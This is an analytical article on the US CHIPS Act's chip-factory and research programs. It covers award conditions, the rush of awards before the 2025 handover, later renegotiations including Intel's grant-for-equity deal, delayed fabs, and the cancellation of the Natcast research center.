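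The best-known criticism of the program was that it tried to do too many things at once. The columnist Ezra Klein called this "everything-bagel liberalism", and Schneider complained about the "heap of riders making demands on companies". Critics usually cited the child care rule, which required any company seeking $150 million or more to submit a plan for giving its factory and construction workers access to child care. Companies also had to meet wage rules and go through environmental review.

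Graves defended the child care rule in his June 2024 interview with Manufacturing Dive. He said access to affordable child care was one of the biggest issues in getting workers to chip plants. He said that with it, "millions" of workers could join, particularly women, who could get the kinds of jobs that usually went to men. He had made a similar point at the Semafor event.

The figure of "millions" makes sense only for the whole economy, since the chip industry forecast a shortage of 67,000 workers by 2030. But the basic argument is plausible, and Micron's behavior supports it. The company was already building a child care center in Boise because, according to Fisher, it knew it needed one to attract staff. That also suggests the rule sometimes called for what companies would have done anyway. Graves was not asked whether the rule slowed the awards, and he did not say.

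Schmidt said he had spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, perhaps 30 minutes of it on child care. The office wanted to see a child care plan but did not insist on particular contents, and it did not score applications numerically. Schmidt has an interest in defending his own program, but he and Fisher readily named other requirements that did cause trouble.

The worst requirement was the prevailing-wage rule, which comes from the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931. The industry accepted the wages themselves, but taking money for a fab meant checking what every contractor had paid since work began, and the Program Office had encouraged companies to start building before their awards came through. For one fab, that could require tracing 20,000 workers who had already left the site. The Labor Department controlled the rules, so the Program Office could not waive them.

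Environmental review was also a serious threat, because a lawsuit could have held up a project. In October 2024, Congress exempted most of the projects from the main federal review, but the office's environmental team had already done much of the work. The exemption did not cover permits from other agencies, and Micron still needed one to fill in wetlands at its New York site. Some security requirements, especially those on cybersecurity and Chinese equipment, also took a lot of negotiation.

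The critics were right that conditions caused delay, but child care was a poor example. Schmidt said Klein's criticism missed that the office judged each application as a whole and discussed it repeatedly with the company. Fisher said national security had to come first in a program like this, but admitted, "We didn't get it perfectly right." He would have prepared for Davis-Bacon much earlier. Sara Myers, the office's chief of staff, noted that publishing a formal funding notice had been a choice. The notice gave the program structure and some protection from criticism, but it led to a long round of comments from other agencies. Fisher worried most that the program had depended on people working around the clock, and that nothing about it seemed "repeatable or sustainable".

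### The rush before January 2025

When Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 5, 2024, the department had announced one final award, to Polar. It announced the other 18 in the nine weeks from November 15 to January 17. Raimondo had said she wanted "almost all" of the money committed before she left office, because a signed contract would be harder for the next administration to change.

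Schmidt recalled asking Fisher that autumn how many big deals KKR, Fisher's old private equity firm, would close by the end of the year. Fisher guessed two or three, while their own office had 15 or 20 to finish within a few months. TSMC's contract helped because other companies were more willing to accept terms that the industry's most important manufacturer had agreed to. The later and smaller awards went through quickly. Corning, the glassmaker, waited ten weeks between its preliminary and final awards for up to $32 million, compared with eight months for Intel.

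The largest awards give little evidence that companies used the deadline to demand more money. TSMC's and Micron's grants barely changed from the preliminary terms, and Samsung's and Intel's fell. Any concessions are more likely to have been in the contract terms.

Graves denied that the election had changed the schedule. On November 20, the day of GlobalFoundries' final award, he told the Albany Times Union that paying out the money as fast as possible "was always the plan". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *CHIPS for America Announces up to $300 million in Funding* (2024) reprinted his remarks. The department had indeed wanted to move fast from the start, and it had been negotiating the GlobalFoundries deal for nine months. But the election clearly added pressure, and Senator Chuck Schumer celebrated the award as "locked in".

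By mid-January the department had awarded more than $33 billion of the $36 billion it had proposed, according to the National Governors Association's *CHIPS AND SCIENCE ACT*. Twelve companies still had only non-binding agreements, some signed in the administration's last week. In November an Albany television station had asked Graves whether he worried about the program under a new president. He said "I don't have any concerns", because both parties had supported the act. The Trump administration soon began reviewing some conditions in the signed awards, Tom's Hardware reported in *White House reviewing CHIPS Act awards, upcoming payments possibly delayed*.

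## What became of the factories and research programs

The Trump administration kept nearly all the factory awards it inherited but canceled most of the research program. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress to get rid of the act and said tariffs would do more to bring chip factories to the United States. Congress instead raised the tax credit for building them from 25 to 35 percent that year, and the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, renegotiated many of the awards.

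### Which fabs are running and which are late

As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had not found any award that the department had publicly withdrawn or reduced, and it described no funded fab that a company had canceled outright. But several will open late:

| Project | First planned opening | Latest date | Reasons given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | Producing by January 2025 | Too few skilled workers |
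| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2027, after slipping to 2028 | Doubts about funding, then AI demand |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, first New York fab | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labor and supply shortages |
| Amkor, Arizona packaging plant | 2027 | 2028 | Move to another site |

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the clearest success. *Investing in American Competitiveness*, which the U.S. Department of Commerce issued as the Biden administration left office, described it as the first plant in the country to make such advanced chips. Intel's Ohio fab is the most doubtful project. In July 2025 the company said it might cancel the fab if it could not find more customers, though it was still building there in June 2026. Micron started work in New York in January 2026 and immediately faced a lawsuit over the project's environmental effects.

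The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reported in *Semiconductors* (2026) that 11 companies other than Intel had completed 24 contract milestones by April 2026, all before their deadlines. But the contracts also give earlier dates by which the companies expect to finish, and companies met those dates only about half the time. Another nine milestones were unfinished and past their expected dates.

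By the same month, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in grants. Intel had received $7.9 billion of this, under special terms. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of their awards.

Ten companies that signed preliminary agreements before Graves left still had no final award in mid-July 2026. The largest of these offers was $750 million for Wolfspeed. Meanwhile the department had made awards to five new companies, and about 70 percent of that grant money went to producers of metals, rare earths and magnets. Chipmakers need some of these materials, but producing them is very different from running the fabs that Graves and Raimondo had talked about.

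The act gave Commerce money for manufacturing incentives through fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. The tax credit closes to new projects at the end of 2026. Signed awards last much longer, with the final project due for completion in October 2033, so the 2026 deadlines matter most for fabs not yet started.

### Intel's grants become shares

In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for 9.9 percent of the company. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's grant for its fabs, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, the military chip program.

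Commerce dropped Intel's remaining construction milestones in exchange for the shares. Each of the company's six projects would count as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. The Ohio project therefore counted as complete about five years before its fab is due to open. Intel no longer has to report to Commerce on the old milestones.

The deal has done well as an investment so far, with GAO valuing the stake at $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026, five times its value when the government acquired it. But the act's purpose was to get fabs built. Michael Schmidt, who had run the CHIPS Program Office, told a Lawfare podcast that "the core objective of industrial policy shouldn't be making money" and that a profit objective would sometimes conflict with national security.

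The government also gave up its main leverage over Intel's construction plans, since it can no longer withhold a payment if a fab falls behind schedule. A September 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), objected that Intel had received the money with "no meaningful strings attached." That is slightly overstated, because the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company stops owning at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business. With the shares at about $103 in July 2026, that would be an expensive penalty. The condition discourages Intel from selling its fabs but does not require it to build new ones.

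The deal's legal basis is also uncertain. Peter Harrell, a contributing editor at Lawfare, told PBS that there were questions about how the government could structure the deal, and Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration might void it.

### What changed in the other awards

Lutnick told a Senate committee in June 2025 that grants worth "4% or less" of a project's cost seemed more appropriate than the ones he had inherited. At the time, only 2 of the 40 funded projects had grants worth 5 percent or less of their cost. In March, TSMC had already brought its grant below 4 percent of its total American investment by raising that investment to $165 billion. Micron did the same about a week after the hearing by promising $200 billion. Neither company gave up any grant money, and Micron received another $275 million, the amount the Biden administration had offered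 for its Virginia plant. Samsung's grant was still worth about 13 percent of its planned investment.

Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Some amendments removed the child care requirements that Graves had defended. Others canceled profit-sharing terms on two projects and revised them on a third. Under those terms, a company that earned far more than it had forecast would have to pay some of the extra to the government, which discouraged applicants from understating their expected profits to get a bigger grant. Removing the terms after the department has set the grant benefits the company without any obvious gain for taxpayers, unless the company concedes something else in return.

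### The goal of 20 percent by 2030

In February 2024 Raimondo set the program's best-known target. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *One Year Later* quotes her as expecting the country to make "roughly 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030," up from none. Logic chips are processors, so Micron's memory fabs do not count toward this target. By January 2025 the department was forecasting "at least" 20 percent.

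Neither the Congressional Research Service nor GAO gives a current figure for the American share of leading-edge chip production. TSMC's faster schedule should help raise the share by 2030, but Intel's delay hurts because a fab that opens that year will add little to the year's output. The share also depends on how much Taiwan and South Korea expand and on what counts as leading-edge by then. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips and its second will make 3-nanometer chips, but the company is already moving to 2-nanometer ones. The country could still reach 20 percent, but it would depend heavily on TSMC.

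### How much credit the subsidies deserve

Some evidence suggests that companies changed their plans because they expected federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2026), by Bilge Erten and colleagues, chip companies in the United States began hiring in anticipation of the funding as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Because hiring costs money, this is better evidence than the companies' own statements for Graves's claim that investments depended on the subsidies.

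Companies were also expecting other help, including a tax credit, so it is unclear how much of their investment was due to the grants that Commerce negotiated. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing*, Todd Fisher, the Program Office's former chief investment officer, put the grants and the tax credit together at $100 billion. If he is right, the credit is worth more than the grant program. Congress later raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent. If all of the $50 billion that Micron first promised to spend qualified, the increase would be worth $5 billion, nearly as much as its original grant.

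Events after January 2025 also make the act's effect harder to judge. TSMC announced its $165 billion plan in March 2025, the same week Trump called for scrapping the act and using tariffs instead. It got no bigger grant for the expansion, so the tariff threat and expected AI business are likelier explanations for the extra investment. A TSMC executive credited "AI-related demand from our customers" for the faster schedule in Arizona. Worldwide chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year before. Still, the 2024 award helped pay for the site that TSMC is now expanding, and a company that already has fabs and suppliers in Arizona can add to them more easily.

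Intel's trouble in Ohio shows that although a subsidy makes a fab cheaper to build, the company still has to find customers for its chips. Intel's September 2025 agreement to work with Nvidia on AI products may help, but it too came after the original award. A former leader of the Program Office told ChinaTalk that the industry's recovery came from several factors, "some market-driven, some about public policy, some about execution." That seems right, though nobody has yet worked out how much each contributed.

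### What the research money was meant to do

In his January 2023 speech to the technology industry, Graves said he was "very excited about the CHIPS program's R&D portfolio" and expected it to help turn research into commercial products.

The National Semiconductor Technology Center was supposed to do much of this. Universities and start-ups may invent promising materials or devices, but they usually cannot afford the equipment to test whether a factory could make them reliably. The center's members would share that equipment. Commerce gave a nonprofit called Natcast the job of running the center, in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. The agreements were worth $7.4 billion, two-thirds of all the research money.

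Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and planned three main facilities:

- a center for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips
- a prototyping plant in Arizona, where members could test new materials and devices before full-scale production
- a center for chip design and collaboration

The first of these was to get $825 million and had begun hiring staff and buying equipment. Its operator was NY Creates, the nonprofit that runs the Albany complex Graves had often held up as a model.

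The advanced packaging program had the narrower purpose of improving how chips are packaged. Chipmakers increasingly rely on packaging to gain speed because it is getting harder to improve performance by shrinking the parts on each chip. In January 2025 Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University for this work. Absolics was developing a glass base for chips to sit on, and Applied Materials was developing a silicon one. Commerce also awarded $285 million for a manufacturing institute that would build digital twins, which are computer models of a production line that engineers can use to try out changes.

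### The slow start

In December 2024 Semafor interviewed Laurie Locascio, who was about to leave as director of NIST, and noted complaints about the slow pace of the research program without naming the critics. Locascio was confident about her work, but in the published interview she defended the research's value more than its speed. She called it "so essential to our future" and urged the next administration to keep paying for it.

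The complaints were justified, at least on spending. By January 2025, 29 months after the act became law, Commerce had awarded $8.2 billion for research but paid out only about $219 million, less than 3 percent, by its own count. The packaging and digital twin awards came in the administration's last month. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because Natcast had to start from nothing, recruit members and choose sites. But the delay meant that the new administration took over a research program that was mostly plans and contracts, with few working laboratories to close if it ended the program.

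### How the research program came apart

In June 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor R&D Programs* made the industry's case for the center, the packaging program, the digital twin institute and NIST's measurement research. Two months later, Commerce canceled Natcast's award. Commerce wrote in its letter that it had consulted the Justice Department and concluded that Natcast's creation had violated federal law, which made the agreement void. The law was apparently the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars agencies from setting up corporations to act for them unless Congress has specifically authorized it.

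Congress had told Commerce to establish the center as a public-private consortium, so the legal problem was with Natcast, not the center. GAO reported the department's reasoning without saying whether it was correct. If it was, the officials who set up Natcast before 2025 share the blame for what followed, because they had put two-thirds of the research budget into an organization that could not lawfully exist. Commerce officials also told GAO that they had changed their approach to the center to fit the current administration's priorities, the same reason they gave for ending awards unrelated to Natcast.

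Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed in September 2025. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but lost $64.1 million to closing costs such as leases. In December, Commerce also ended the digital twin award. The institute, which had signed up more than 100 members, shut down two months later.

The packaging awards wound down more slowly. One recipient was paid about $11.3 million for work through April 2025, kept completing milestones without further payment until February 2026, and then stopped work. Commerce terminated a second award in April 2026 before paying anything, and the third recipient had also received nothing. In July officials were still deciding what to do with the other two awards.

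GAO's August 2026 report put the canceled awards at $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. Commerce had spent only about 5 percent of the total. The report also found that:

- Commerce lost at least two years of planning for the center.
- Its new charter for the center, issued in April 2026, has Commerce running it directly, but officials had not yet contacted the Defense or Energy departments or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part.
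- Commerce let the program's industry advisory committee lapse.
- It had no detailed plan or timetable for doing what the law requires.

GAO recommended that Commerce make such plans for the center, the packaging program and the committee, and the department agreed. One part of the original program survived. NIST's own scientists are continuing 64 of 65 projects on measurement and standards, and the other is finished. The projects had cost about $347 million by December 2025, more than two-thirds of all research spending so far. Their finished and ongoing work includes 91 publications and 25 proposed or published standards.

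In Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Willy Shih*, Shih said he feared that the research cuts reflected "a more short-term transactional view of the industry." The awards that replaced the canceled ones give his concern some support.

### From shared laboratories to company investments

In September 2025 Commerce invited proposals for research on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and other subjects, and said it might ask for shares, royalties or some other return. By mid-July 2026 it had made three awards, worth $900 million in all, and was taking shares in each company. SandboxAQ got $500 million to use AI to search for new chip materials, I-Pulse got $250 million for chips that can survive harsh conditions, and xLight got $150 million for a new light source for lithography.

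The department had also reached preliminary agreements worth about $2 billion with nine quantum computing projects. At the end of July, it signed letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million, mostly for technology that AI systems need. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) lists memory, packaging and integrated photonics, which moves data with light, among the technologies. GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million for optical connections between AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that stacks and connects chips.

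In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Cytera (2026) welcomed this as a shift from subsidizing fabs to addressing bottlenecks in AI computing. Moving data between processors does limit large AI models, and a few hundred million dollars can do more for a small company than for a $30 billion fab. But the change is less new than it looks, because the original program already covered packaging, and Commerce was leaving its packaging awards unpaid while it offered money to Multibeam for related work.

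In October 2026 Commerce signed four more letters of intent, worth up to $389 million, for chips used in energy systems, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026). The new awards and offers total about $4.2 billion. Nearly half of that is for quantum computing, and about a fifth is from the July letters for AI hardware.

The bigger difference is that Natcast's laboratories would have been open to any member, including start-ups that could not afford their own equipment, while the new awards go to individual companies. The government gets a share of the profits if those companies succeed. The awards may produce useful technology sooner, but they do not replace a shared place to test ideas. They are also closer to picking winners, which Graves had said the program would avoid.

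### Graves since leaving office

Graves does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these changes. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's end-of-term statement, he said the department's work had made the country "safer, more successful, and better prepared". His 2026 speaker biography mentions semiconductors only in connection with his trade missions to Korea and Japan.

In November 2024, Graves was confident that support from both parties would protect the program. He was mostly right about the factory awards, which companies had signed as binding contracts and which were bringing construction jobs to states run by both parties, but he was wrong about the research program. Locascio made the same mistake in December, when she told Semafor she was optimistic because "science and technology is not politics."
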